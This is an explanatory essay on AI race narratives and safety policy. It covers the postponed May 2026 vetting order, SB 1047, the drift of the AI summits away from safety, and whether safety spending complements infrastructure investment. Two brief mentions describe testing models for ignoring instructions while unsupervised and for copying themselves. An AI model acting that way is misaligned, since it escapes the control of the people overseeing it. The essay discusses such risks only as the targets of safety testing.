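# Do AI race narratives push safety aside, and are safety and infrastructure investment complements?

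## What the race argument and the complements argument claim

On 21 May 2026 President Donald Trump postponed an executive order on vetting the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems, hours before the planned signing. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and everyone else, and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", as Binkley and O'Brien reported in *Trump says he’s calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (2026).

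The remark draws on the race narrative, an account of AI development as a contest between nations that one of them will win. The race argument is the inference from this narrative that governments should avoid rules that slow domestic AI developers, because such rules help the rival. Critics reply that such talk pushes safety off the agenda. Many of them also make the complements argument, which is that safety work raises the return on investment in AI infrastructure and deployment, so that more of one justifies more of the other. A safety measure is any rule, test, commitment or sum of money, binding or voluntary, whose purpose is to prevent serious harm from AI.

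### Some basic terms

An AI model is the program behind a service such as a chatbot, and a frontier model is one of the most capable general models at a given time. Pre-release testing means checking a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before its developer releases it. Testers might check whether the model can help a novice break into a company's network, or whether it ignores instructions when it works unsupervised. The order that Trump postponed concerned this stage. Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026) describes "a voluntary framework" under which companies would share new models with the government before the public could use them.

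Officials wanted the order because new models had become very good at finding flaws in software. That ability is just as useful to a thief as to a bank's engineers, who can repair the flaws. A technology with both civilian and military or harmful uses is called dual-use, and AI is an unusually broad example. *The Algorithms of August* (2018), from the Washington think tank CNAS, likened AI more to electricity or the combustion engine than to a weapon, and predicted that the line between its civilian and military uses would be blurry. So a rule for commercial chatbots can look like a rule for a strategic asset, and a company that sells chatbots can present itself as a strategic asset.

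AI infrastructure consists of the data centres, chips, power supply and networks on which companies train and run AI. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* calls the present build-out "century-defining" and describes a scramble for energy to power it. Owners pay for the buildings and chips long before the income arrives. If customers leave or a court takes the service off the market, the owners still owe their debts, and economists call the assets stranded.

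### The race argument, link by link

People who use the race argument seldom spell it out, and Trump's remark about the lead gives only the middle of it. In full it is a chain of four links:

1. Safety rules slow the developers who have to obey them.
2. Slower developers lose their country's lead over the rival.
3. Losing the lead does grave national harm.
4. That harm is greater than the harm the rules would have prevented.

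Each link can be true while the next is false, and each needs different evidence. The evidence on whether rules slow developers comes from release schedules and compliance budgets. Whether the delay ends the country's lead depends on the size of that lead, measured as the time a rival needs to match the leader's present capability. A three-week test uses up a small part of an eight-month lead but all of a two-week lead.

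The harm from losing the race depends on what the winner gains, and proponents differ widely on that. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, in a passage that Arbel and Tokson quote in *The AI Race Isn’t Real* (2026), says that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will be able to set global standards and gain "broad economic and military benefits". Other proponents have in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Some of them believe that the first country to build it could dominate the world, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). Losing independence to such a country would be much harder to reverse than losing market share, so the belief that the winner could dominate the world supports far greater sacrifices and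 needs far stronger evidence.

The last step in the race argument is a comparison of harms. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who wrote in an essay against safety regulation that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". If he is right, almost any domestic AI accident would be less harmful than losing the race. Rendall and colleagues describe an equally large risk from racing. They think a race to AGI also makes people more likely to lose control of systems far more intelligent than they are, and that the country that finished first would lose control too.

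The four links only partly state one premise, that a lead in the AI race lasts. A lead that vanishes within weeks can hardly be worth much. Gilad Abiri, a law professor, uses the name "Regulation Sacrifice" for giving up safety oversight to win the race. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) identifies this premise and two others behind the sacrifice, that removing rules speeds up innovation and that a country that races without safeguards ends up more secure. He rejects all three, but the argument fails if even one is false.

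Someone who gives each of the four links in the chain an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier links are true, should give the whole chain about a 41% chance. That may still be enough to act on if the harm is very large, but the case then depends on the size of the harm and on the particular rule, because a duty to report test results and a ban on training large models would slow developers by different amounts. The slogan specifies neither the size of the harm nor the rule. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, has documented the same inference in fights over antitrust and privacy law, where dangerous models are not the issue. A legislator can't use an argument that applies equally to every rule to decide which rules to drop.

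### The complements argument, link by link

This chain starts with a failure, such as a model helping criminals shut down a hospital or a chatbot injuring people who rely on it. Regulators halt the service, victims sue, some countries ban the product and customers stop trusting it. Data centres built to serve those customers then stand idle or earn less than their owners expected. Safety work protects the investment by making such failures rarer.

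*AI race 'raises risk of tech Hindenburg disaster'* (Sample, 2026) reports a warning from Michael Wooldridge, a professor of AI at Oxford, that the commercial rush to release AI tools raises the risk of a disaster like that of the Hindenburg, the German passenger airship that burned in 1937. Wooldridge fears that such a disaster would make people lose confidence in the whole technology, which would hurt careful companies as well as the careless one that caused it.

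In economics, two investments are complements if more of one raises the marginal return on the other, meaning the benefit from one more unit of it. They are substitutes if more of one lowers that return. Brakes and powerful engines are complements because better brakes let a driver safely use more of the engine's speed. Two heaters in a small room are substitutes because the second adds little once the first has warmed the air.

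Two investments can compete for the same budget without being substitutes, though people often confuse the two ideas. A car maker with a fixed budget must take the money for better brakes from somewhere, perhaps from the engine, yet better brakes and a better engine each make the other more valuable. Likewise, chips and safety are not substitutes just because an AI company has to choose this quarter between more chips and more safety researchers. They would be substitutes if the safety measure reduced what the next data centre could earn, for instance by holding models back so long that expensive chips aged unused.

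Suppose a company spends $10 billion on a data centre that will bring in $12 billion if the service keeps running and nothing if a serious failure forces a shutdown. With a one-in-five chance of shutdown, the expected income is $9.6 billion, which is less than the data centre cost. Safety work that cuts the chance to one in twenty raises the expected income to $11.4 billion, so the work is worth $1.8 billion. If the company builds a second such data centre for the same model, the same work is worth $3.6 billion, because one failure would stop both. The result depends on how likely a shutdown is and how far safety work reduces that likelihood.

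Like the race argument, this one fails if any of its steps is false. The public may care little about a failure. A halt may affect only one firm, whose customers move to a competitor, so the industry's data centres stay full. Or the safety work may not prevent the failures that matter.

The complements argument also does not justify regulation by itself. If safety is profitable, companies already have a reason to provide it, so an executive could accept every step of the argument and still oppose a testing law. The case for a law needs a further premise, for example that a company that skimps on safety bears only part of the resulting losses. Wooldridge's airship example suggests how that could happen. The firm that causes the disaster loses its own customers but also frightens away its competitors' customers, and it has no reason to count its competitors' losses when it sets its safety budget.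 Abiri makes a stronger claim, that investment flows towards regulated markets because clear rules reduce uncertainty. That claim concerns how rules affect investors, and it could be false even if safety work is profitable.

### Neglect, speed and returns

Disputes over the two arguments tend to conflate three questions that can have different answers: whether the race narrative causes people to neglect safety, whether safety slows development, and whether safety raises the return on investment.

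A politician who mentions China and then drops a rule might have dropped it anyway, so such cases alone don't show that the race narrative causes neglect of safety. Kahn, in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (2026), reports that the former White House AI czar David Sacks and Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg lobbied the president against signing the May order. Concern about the lead over China may have decided the matter, or it may have been the most presentable reason for a decision with other causes. Arbel and Tokson allow for both possibilities in companies, where a race can create real pressure to put safety second or merely serve as "a convenient alibi" for doing so.

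Many participants take for granted that safety slows AI development. Vice President JD Vance said of the administration's approach to risky new models that "we're trying to balance that safety against innovation", which presumes that more of one means less of the other. Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University and a former Senate policy fellow, called testing the most capable models before release a "reasonable idea" but worried that it could greatly reduce innovation and speed if government scrutiny took too long, Binkley and O'Brien report. Some of the theory also assumes that safety is slower. *To regulate or not* (2019) presents a mathematical model of an AI race in which participants who act safely pay a cost *c* greater than zero and advance at speed 1, while those who ignore safety pay nothing and advance at a speed *s* greater than 1. Such a model can show what follows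 from that assumption, but it isn't evidence that the assumption is true.

A delay does not necessarily reduce returns. A safety test could push back a model's release by a month and still leave the data centre's owner better off, just as a fire inspection delays a hotel's opening but makes the hotel easier to insure and fill.

Someone can also agree that the race narrative leads to neglect of safety and think the neglect is justified. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth takes roughly this position on military AI. In the order that Arbel and Tokson quote, he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", alignment being the match between what an AI system does and what people want from it. Proving that safety has suffered doesn't rebut Hegseth, because he already concedes the point. A critic would do better to dispute his claim that moving too slowly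 is the greater risk.

Some defences of speed are more developed than that. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of commissioned papers, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that much of the danger comes from the long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives, when governments can easily misjudge one another. Faster development would shorten that period. Her argument concerns stability between states, and it holds only if developing AGI sooner does not make its arrival more dangerous.

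The opposite mistake is to assume that if people are racing, speed must be good for them. Grace, in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), grants that AI developers say they are racing and plainly behave that way, but she doubts that going fast is clearly good for them, even on purely selfish grounds. If she is right, the last two links of the race argument fail even when a determined rival is close behind.

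### Race rhetoric and an actual race

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguished the risks of the race narrative from those of an actual race to develop AI, a distinction later writers have relied on. The risks they cited included corner-cutting on safety and governance and a greater danger of conflict. They also thought the rhetoric reflected real shifts in the strategy of companies and states.

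A race narrative and a real race are easy to confuse because they can do the same damage. A government that believes a rival is close behind may drop a testing rule whether or not the belief is true. A developer with a real competitor a month behind may cut its testing even if no politician has ever spoken of a race. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) says that the race, "whether a mere narrative or a harsh reality", makes technical precautions less likely. But the remedies are different. Better information about the rival may be enough to correct a false belief. If the rival really is close, that information will only add to the pressure, and the competitors need an agreement or a rule that binds them all.

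Researchers dispute which of the two describes the present. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that the narrative had taken hold in the United States, while China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. A year earlier, two of the same three authors, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, had gone further in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), denying that a race to AGI was under way at all. They pointed to the small sums that governments were investing in cutting-edge systems, the movement of talent between laboratories and countries, and the many frontier models that developers had released for anyone to download. All three are evidence about states. Companies do compete hard, and the pressure that worries Wooldridge is commercial, so even if nations are not racing, it remains unclear how much time a given firm will spend on testing.

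The narrative may also help cause the race. Arbel and Tokson describe the mechanism as a security dilemma, in which one state takes a step to defend itself, another sees it as a threat and responds in kind, and both end up less safe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest why beliefs would matter so much. Under the payoffs they sketch, which they admit they are unsure about, racing is in a country's interest only if its opponent races too, so each side's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Contributors to a Cambridge University essay collection argue that the arms-race framing is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can be self-fulfilling, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*.

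Direct evidence of this is thin, but Transformer reports one anecdote. The policy researcher Samm Sacks was at an AI conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025 when the American AI Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant there said that the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

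## Who uses the race argument, and for which policies

### From China's 2017 plan to the AI Action Plan

According to Transformer, American fears of losing an AI race to China took hold in 2017, after China's cabinet, the State Council, issued a national plan for AI that July. In the plan, which DigiChina translated in *Full Translation* (2017), the council called AI "a new focus of international competition" and set three targets for China: to draw level with the leading countries by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. The council also conceded that China trailed developed countries in basic theory, high-end chips and talent.

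The same plan also calls for regulation. By 2025 the council wanted a first set of AI laws and ethical norms, and the means to assess the security of AI systems. So although the plan alarmed Washington, it is weak evidence that China intended to win by leaving AI unregulated.

Some American companies began using the race argument straight away. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep pace. The New Yorker, as cited by Transformer, reported that one official later concluded the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch".

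Mark Zuckerberg brought China into a debate about regulation in April 2018. Senators were questioning him because Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users. Senator Orrin Hatch asked which new laws would help and which would not. According to the US Congress hearing record, Zuckerberg answered that companies should obtain "special consent for sensitive features like face recognition", but that American firms still had to be able to innovate there "or else we are going to fall behind Chinese competitors". The AI Now Institute presents this as a warning about consent requirements, which is a little unfair to him because he accepted a consent rule and used China to argue against going too far with it.

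Mark Zuckerberg's private notes for the hearing were blunter. A news photographer's picture of them showed a line on a possible break-up of Facebook that read, in part, "break up strengthens Chinese companies". AI Now describes the same argument being used in 2021, when the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, published a paper on the national security problems it saw in a set of House antitrust bills. Twelve former senior defence officials then signed a similarly worded letter. Politico found that all twelve had ties to organisations that large technology companies funded or were linked to.

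In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired, warned that China's progress "should concern all Americans". According to Transformer, its main proposals were more federal research money, a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial AI suppliers, and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. The commission used the race narrative mostly to ask for money and trade restrictions, and none of these proposals would cut safety rules. When it closed in October 2021, Schmidt continued its work through a privately funded successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project.

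The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen cited rivalry with China while arguing openly against safety regulation. In a June 2023 essay on the website of his firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), he dismissed most fears about AI as a moral panic. He granted that AI would help criminals but thought existing laws already covered the crimes. He wrote that the scariest risk was that China would use AI for "authoritarian population control" and spread the same systems abroad through its 5G networks and development loans. He urged the West to "lean into AI as hard as we possibly can" and closed with "We win, they lose" (quoted in Guzman 2023).

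Andreessen also said on Joe Rogan's podcast that he could have two different conversations with the same person in Washington (Mollman, *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations in D.C. ‘go very differently’*, 2023). By his account, the government wanted to damage technology companies in the first conversation, but once he mentioned China, the official wanted American AI to succeed.

In 2024 his firm paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before release. According to the site, the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Vice President JD Vance used the same reasoning at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. He said that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry" and cautioned allies against partnering with authoritarian regimes that use AI for surveillance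 and propaganda, as Abiri documents.

In March 2025, companies sent the White House their suggestions for a national AI plan. Transformer found that OpenAI's submission mentions China more than 30 times and invokes it in every proposal. The company warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and offered a voluntary partnership with the federal government. It also complained that a patchwork of rules put American leadership at risk. Google asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models. In July, the administration published its AI Action Plan, which proposed removing regulatory barriers, discouraging state AI laws, speeding up infrastructure projects, exporting American AI and increasing government purchases of it, above all by the Defense Department.

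### One premise, opposite policies

People who agree that America must win the AI race disagree about whether to restrict China's access to chips. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Several of its officials came to believe that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that the first country to reach it would gain lasting dominance. Training frontier models takes enormous numbers of advanced chips, so denying them to China seemed like the way to stop it from reaching AGI first.

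Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, holds a similar view. In a 2024 essay he described an "entente strategy", which he credited to a draft from the research organisation RAND. A group of democracies would scale up AI quickly while restricting their rivals' access to chips. They would then offer authoritarian countries a share of the economic benefits in return for moving towards liberal democracy. Countries that refused would face the group's superior, AI-equipped military. At a Washington conference covered in Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers*, Amodei said that selling advanced chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country".

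Nvidia, which designs most of the chips covered by the export controls, called the controls "misguided" and argued that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, agreed, saying that winning meant "the world runs on the American technology stack". He preferred having Chinese AI run on American chips to giving China a strong reason to build its own. The Trump administration moved to let Nvidia and AMD sell some chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue. Phenomenal World (2025) describes this as a shift from guarding America's advantage in chips to exploiting it by exporting chips, data storage and models together.

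The two camps disagree about what the race is for. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, said at the same conference that the country needed a "metric for winning" and that his was market share. He has also called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". If he is right about AGI, keeping chips from China mainly costs American firms sales and gives Chinese chipmakers a protected home market, but if Amodei is right, every large shipment could bring a dangerous rival closer to a decisive technology. Both agree that America must beat China, so that argument can't settle which of them is right.

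Think tanks are split in the same way. Writing for the Hudson Institute, David Feith calls computing power China's principal chokepoint and argues that the American advantage will last only if policy preserves it. The R Street Institute's *America Can Still Lose the AI Race* argues that poorly communicated export controls have led other countries to push out American suppliers, which gives China an opening.

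The table sets out the main policies that people have justified by the race, with the further premise that each one needs.

| Policy | Who has tied it to the race | What must also be true | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter AI regulation | Vance, Senator Ted Cruz, OpenAI | Rules slow American developers enough to change who leads | Abiri |
| Limits on chip exports | Biden administration, Anthropic | Chips largely decide who builds the most powerful AI first | Transformer |
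| Chip sales abroad | Nvidia, Sacks, Krishnan | Winning means supplying most of the world's users | Axios and Transformer |
| Military AI contracts | Palantir, Scale AI | The armed force that adopts AI fastest gains the advantage | Transformer |
| Faster building of data centres | OpenAI | A shortage of data centres is holding developers back | Transformer |
| Freer training on copyrighted work | OpenAI | American models need that data to stay ahead | Transformer |
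| No break-up of large technology firms | Facebook, CCIA | American firms need their size to compete | AI Now Institute |
| Government capacity to assess powerful models | Anthropic | Officials must know what rivals' and domestic models can do | Abiri |

In the last row, the race argument supports a safety measure. In its March 2025 submission, Anthropic supported American "dominance" in AI and asked the government to remove procedural barriers to rapid deployment, but it also wanted federal agencies to be able to assess any powerful AI system quickly. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, used the race argument in a similar way in 2023 when he launched a framework for AI legislation, warning that the Chinese Communist Party could leap ahead and set the rules itself. Navrina Singh, who runs the AI governance company Credo AI, based a brief version of the complements argument on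 the race narrative when she said at the Axios conference that America would fail to beat China if businesses and consumers did not trust its safety framework.

The Biden administration also used the race narrative to argue against tolerating domestic monopolies. Its July 2021 executive order held that the right answer to foreign monopolies was more competition at home. Axios concludes that the race has become an "all-purpose card" that can support almost any position in AI policy.

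Companies still use the race argument. In July 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published an open letter against restrictions on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. He argued that American leadership depended on an open ecosystem, and more than 100 companies signed. The Internet Governance Project (2026) points out that Anthropic did not. The project also thinks Anthropic is incoherent because it wants China to have fewer chips while supporting an international effort to control the pace of AI development, which would need China's cooperation. These positions are compatible, because a government can restrict a rival's supplies while negotiating with it, and the restrictions may even give it something to bargain with. Combining them is still risky, because the restrictions may also destroy the trust that an agreement needs.

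### Counting and tracing the rhetoric

The only large count of race language here comes from "Mainframes", a paper by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank. CSET researchers searched more than 4,000 English-language articles from 2012 to 2019 in Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs. They looked for passages that described AI development as a competition between two or more actors, using phrases such as "arms race", "Sputnik moment" or "battle for talent". They then sorted each use by whether the writer was explaining the state of the world, motivating a change in policy or criticising the competition frame.

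The number of articles with the race frame grew, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015, two years before China's plan. Most uses were explanatory. In the United States, people in the technology sector, the Senate and the Defense Department most often used the frame to motivate policy. Abroad, the French and Russian governments did so most often.

The researchers counted rivalry between companies as well as between countries, and their sample stops before the export controls, ChatGPT and the state bills, so the 2015 peak does not mean that talk of a race with China faded before it became politically important. The more useful finding is that technology companies and defence officials were already leading users of the frame for motivation years before the fights over frontier models. However, two of the three outlets are American publications on defence or foreign policy, which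 probably raised the count for the Senate and the Pentagon.

AI Now instead assembled a timeline of lobbying papers, testimony and legislation. It concluded that the race argument had grown from a "sporadic talking point" into an institutional position, with the same people moving between government commissions, industry and private policy groups. The timeline can show who made the argument and when, but not how common it was, because the researchers went looking for instances of it. AI Now also notes that China was fining and restraining Alibaba and Tencent while American lobbyists cited China as a reason to leave American technology giants alone.

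*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) uses thematic analysis to group passages of testimony from the Senate's 2023 and 2024 AI hearings by recurring idea. One such idea was "AI nationalism", the belief that American companies promote the country's culture, values and interests by building AI. Altman supported it with stories about small businesses. The paper calls this contradictory because the most powerful technology companies buy AI start-ups or hire away their founders.

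Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who helped draw the distinction between race narratives and real races in 2018, is the harshest critic. His paper "The Most Dangerous Fiction" (2025) concludes that the story of China racing America to superintelligence, and then turning victory into lasting dominance, "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall and colleagues). "When the Chips are Down" (2026), which he wrote with Liu, Snell and Hashim, traces the technology industry's use of the story across export controls, military partnerships and deregulation. Transformer's article, which draws on that research, shows that companies told the story in newspaper advertisements, white papers and hearings, but that alone doesn't show that any legislator voted differently because of it.

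Chinese leaders also use competitive language about AI. Abiri quotes Xi Jinping telling officials in 2018 to take "the high ground" in core AI technologies, and a Chinese ambassador accusing "a certain developed country" of seeking technological hegemony. Abiri sees a milder form of the Regulation Sacrifice in Beijing too. Chinese regulators dropped a proposed blanket licensing requirement from their final 2023 rules for generative AI, though they kept security assessments, algorithm filings and strict control of content. Americans therefore did not invent the wider rivalry, but none of this amounts to a race for superintelligence, which is the specific story that Ó hÉigeartaigh calls American-made.

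### Abiri's three assumptions

Abiri defines the Regulation Sacrifice as the belief that moving a month faster always does more for national security than the oversight that would have caused a month's delay. This is stricter than a general dislike of regulation. Its adherents accept some risk to privacy and security now because they expect the winner of the race to write the rules later, from a position of strength. Abiri calls the doctrine's three premises "durable lead", "low drag" and "net strategic benefit".

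Abiri disputes the premise that a lead in AI would last, pointing out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. He also disputes the premise that removing rules speeds developers up, relying partly on research into environmental rules, including a review that found their effects on competitiveness were generally small. That research is suggestive, but fitting a filter in a factory differs from waiting for a test result in a laboratory, so the argument needs evidence specific to AI.

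Abiri assesses the net strategic benefit of racing without safeguards over three periods. He expects weaker rules to help hackers and propagandists in the near term and people who want biological weapons in the medium term. In the long term, he expects them to increase the chance that developers deploy AGI they can't control. Rivals and criminals can exploit the weaker rules in the first two periods without winning the race, so deregulation could leave the leading country worse off even while it leads.

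Critics can challenge these assumptions, but Abiri defines the position so broadly that it is rather easy to refute. Few people would claim that speed is worth more than *any* reduction in risk. Altman asked senators in May 2025 for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down", which leaves room for some rules. A moderate defender could give up the general doctrine and still argue that a particular rule, such as a long licensing procedure for every new model, weakens security more than it strengthens it. To answer that argument, a critic would have to discuss the rule itself.

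### The case for taking the argument seriously

Defenders of the race argument have a good reason to worry about who controls powerful AI. Even AI Now, which opposes their conclusions, calls the Chinese government's record of surveillance and intrusion well documented. Andreessen also gives a plausible account of how such technology spreads, in which a company offers a president cameras and software to help control the population, and many presidents would find the offer attractive. If AI becomes decisive in war, an authoritarian state with the best systems could coerce its neighbours as well as its citizens. People living under such a government might have no later chance to correct the mistake, whereas a democracy that regulated chatbots too lightly could still pass a law.

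Defenders also doubt that China would comply with an international agreement on AI. NIPP (2026), a defence policy think tank, argues that American courts and agencies would enforce one, while the Chinese Communist Party would prevent enforcement in China. China is behind in foundation models and the hardware to run them, so an agreement that slowed everyone else would help it catch up. NIPP compares the situation with Germany under the Versailles Treaty and with Soviet conduct in nuclear arms control. The comparison is a reason to insist on verification before signing a treaty. It is a weaker argument against a domestic rule that prevents harm to Americans whether or not China copies it.

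Both points concern the harm of losing the race. Neither shows that a given rule would cause the loss, and NIPP's point applies mainly to agreements that bind only one side in practice. But both are claims about the world, and who pays the people making them isn't enough reason to dismiss them.

People who make the race argument often have a lot of money at stake. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, warned a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States, and his company won a $249 million Defense Department contract in 2022. Palantir, whose chief executive says that either America or its adversaries will own AI, won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that "the free world's very survival is at stake" and called for a trillion-dollar expansion of computing and energy.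 Shortly afterwards he launched a hedge fund, now said to manage over $1.5 billion, that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres. That could suggest self-interest, but someone who sincerely believed the forecast might well invest the same way.

Other people who use the argument have no such obvious stake. Transformer traces the 2022 chip controls partly to officials such as Jason Matheny, who had studied risks to human survival at Oxford before working on national security. Those controls cost American chipmakers sales. Officials can have other interests, in their careers or their agencies' budgets, and Amodei's company would benefit if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips. Still, commercial motives don't explain every fear of Chinese AI, because they don't fit the people who wrote the policy.

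A speaker's interest in a claim affects how much weight the claim deserves. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that China is close behind. A lobbyist who profits from that claim might make it 95% of the time if it were true and 90% of the time if it were false, so hearing it should raise the listener's estimate only to about 51%. Hearing it from someone who would make it 60% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false should raise the estimate to 75%. An interested speaker's claim may therefore carry almost no information, but that doesn't make it evidence of the opposite.

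Andreessen accepts that questioning people's motives doesn't refute their arguments, though he applies this principle unevenly. His essay divides supporters of AI regulation into "Baptists", who sincerely want a ban, and "Bootleggers", who profit from one, as smugglers did under Prohibition. He places paid AI safety researchers among the Bootleggers, but adds that it "isn't sufficient to simply identify the actors and impugn their motives". The principle applies to him, his opponents and his critics. One critic, Transformer, discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which also funded RAND and CSET, two of the organisations whose influence on Biden's chip policy the article examines.

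Motives better explain which policy a speaker attaches to the race. Nvidia sells chips and wants to export them, OpenAI trains on copyrighted text and wants freer use of it, and Scale AI sold to the Pentagon and wanted it to buy more AI. This pattern is a reason to check with particular care whether the rivalry justifies the policy. For example, Wang's spending comparison can be checked against the two countries' budgets, but even if it is correct, it doesn't show that buying from Scale AI would close the gap.

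## What happened to safety measures when the race was invoked, 2023 to 2026

In the autumn of 2023, governments were adding safety measures. President Joe Biden signed an executive order requiring developers of the largest AI models to report their safety tests to the federal government, and Britain hosted the first international AI Safety Summit. The Group of Seven (G7), a forum of rich democracies, agreed on a voluntary code of conduct that asked developers to test for biological threats and whether models could copy themselves. By the summer of 2025, Donald Trump had revoked Biden's order, and the G7 leaders had issued a statement on AI that does not contain the word "safety", as Kraus noted in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (2025).

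Talk of a race with China increased over the same period. This may have helped defeat safety measures, but the timing alone doesn't establish that, since each measure had other opponents too. The measures that survived matter just as much, because a history that covered only the defeats would make any argument against safety measures look decisive.

### Biden's order and California's SB 1047

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. Three days later he signed a replacement that made American dominance in AI the aim of federal policy, so the race was part of the official reasoning. But the Republican platform of July 2024 had already promised the repeal, on the grounds that the order held back innovation and imposed left-wing ideas on the technology.

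That second complaint had little to do with China. Kraus explains that some Republicans suspect people who talk about "AI safety" of really wanting to promote left-wing social causes. Senator Ted Cruz, for example, accused an AI policy nonprofit of promoting "so-called 'safety' standards" in line with what he called Biden-era censorship. A president who shared this view and revoked dozens of Biden's other orders on the same day had reason enough to revoke this one, even without a foreign rival.

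The repeal ended developers' duty to report their tests, but some testing continued. The government kept its AI Safety Institute, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and gave it the added task of guarding American technology against burdensome foreign rules. In early 2026, the Commerce Department announced that frontier developers had voluntarily agreed to let CAISI test their models before release (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026, *AI Governance by Phone Call*).

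SB 1047, the California bill on testing powerful models, is weaker evidence that race narratives push safety aside than critics of the race argument sometimes suppose. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down, and the state could have sued them over catastrophic harm. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

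Opponents had warned that the bill would help China, but Newsom's veto message doesn't mention China. He objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that it didn't consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He feared it could give the public a false sense of security. He also wrote about protecting innovation in California, home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. That is a concern about competition, but it applies equally to companies leaving for other states, such as Texas.

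OpenAI, Google, Meta and several Democratic members of Congress had opposed the bill. Newsom may have found the China argument persuasive and left it out of his message, but his objections to the bill's design and pressure from a large local industry are enough to explain the veto.

### From safety to prosperity at the summits

The international retreat began when AI summits shifted away from risk, which had been the main subject in Britain in 2023 and Seoul in 2024. France called the next one, held in Paris in February 2025, an AI *Action* Summit. It ended with investment pledges of more than a hundred billion, and the United States and Britain refused to sign a closing statement on AI ethics. In his speech there, Vance criticised "hand-wringing about safety". Britain then renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and dropped its plan to study bias.

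The G7 leaders followed in June 2025 with their Statement on AI for Prosperity. Kraus found that it focused mainly on the strain on power grids and the risk that some people would miss out on the technology. It doesn't mention AI-assisted biological weapons or fraud using faked video, though the G7's own code of conduct had covered biological threats two years earlier. That summer, NATO also published a plan to "win the technology adoption race", accepting some procedural risk in order to adopt new technology within 24 months.

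NATO openly used the race argument. Kraus lists the race as one of several causes of the wider shift. The others include the new American administration, its dislike of foreign regulation of American companies, industry lobbying and the growing evidence that AI was useful and profitable. Governments that wanted to avoid a quarrel with Trump over tariffs or Ukraine also had a reason to keep quiet about AI rules.

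Trump can't be the whole explanation. In late 2023, a year before his election, France joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for general-purpose models in the European Union's AI Act. The three governments wanted companies to regulate themselves so that European firms could "carry our voice and values in the global race of AI". Eighteen months earlier, France had proposed extending the Act to such models.

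In between, OpenAI had released ChatGPT, and the French start-up Mistral had raised €105 million. Cédric O, a Mistral co-founder and former French minister for digital affairs, warned that high compliance costs "could kill Mistral". The French government now had a national company to protect, whose strongest competitors were American. This resembled a race argument, but the aim was to catch up with an ally's companies, and ordinary industrial policy would have led the government to the same position.

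Diplomatic work on safety continued. Britain held its first AI dialogue with China, several national institutes tested models together, and an international panel of scientists kept reporting on AI risks with British support. After the Paris summit, Anthropic evidently saw addressing the risks of AI and "the need for democracies to keep the lead" as compatible, since it asked for the next summit to give both a central place.

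### The order postponed on 21 May 2026

The race argument had its clearest effect in May 2026, when the White House cancelled a ceremony for Trump to sign an order on AI and cybersecurity about three hours before it was due to start. Trump gave the American lead over China as his reason. The White House had invited the heads of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft the day before, and some executives were already in the air.

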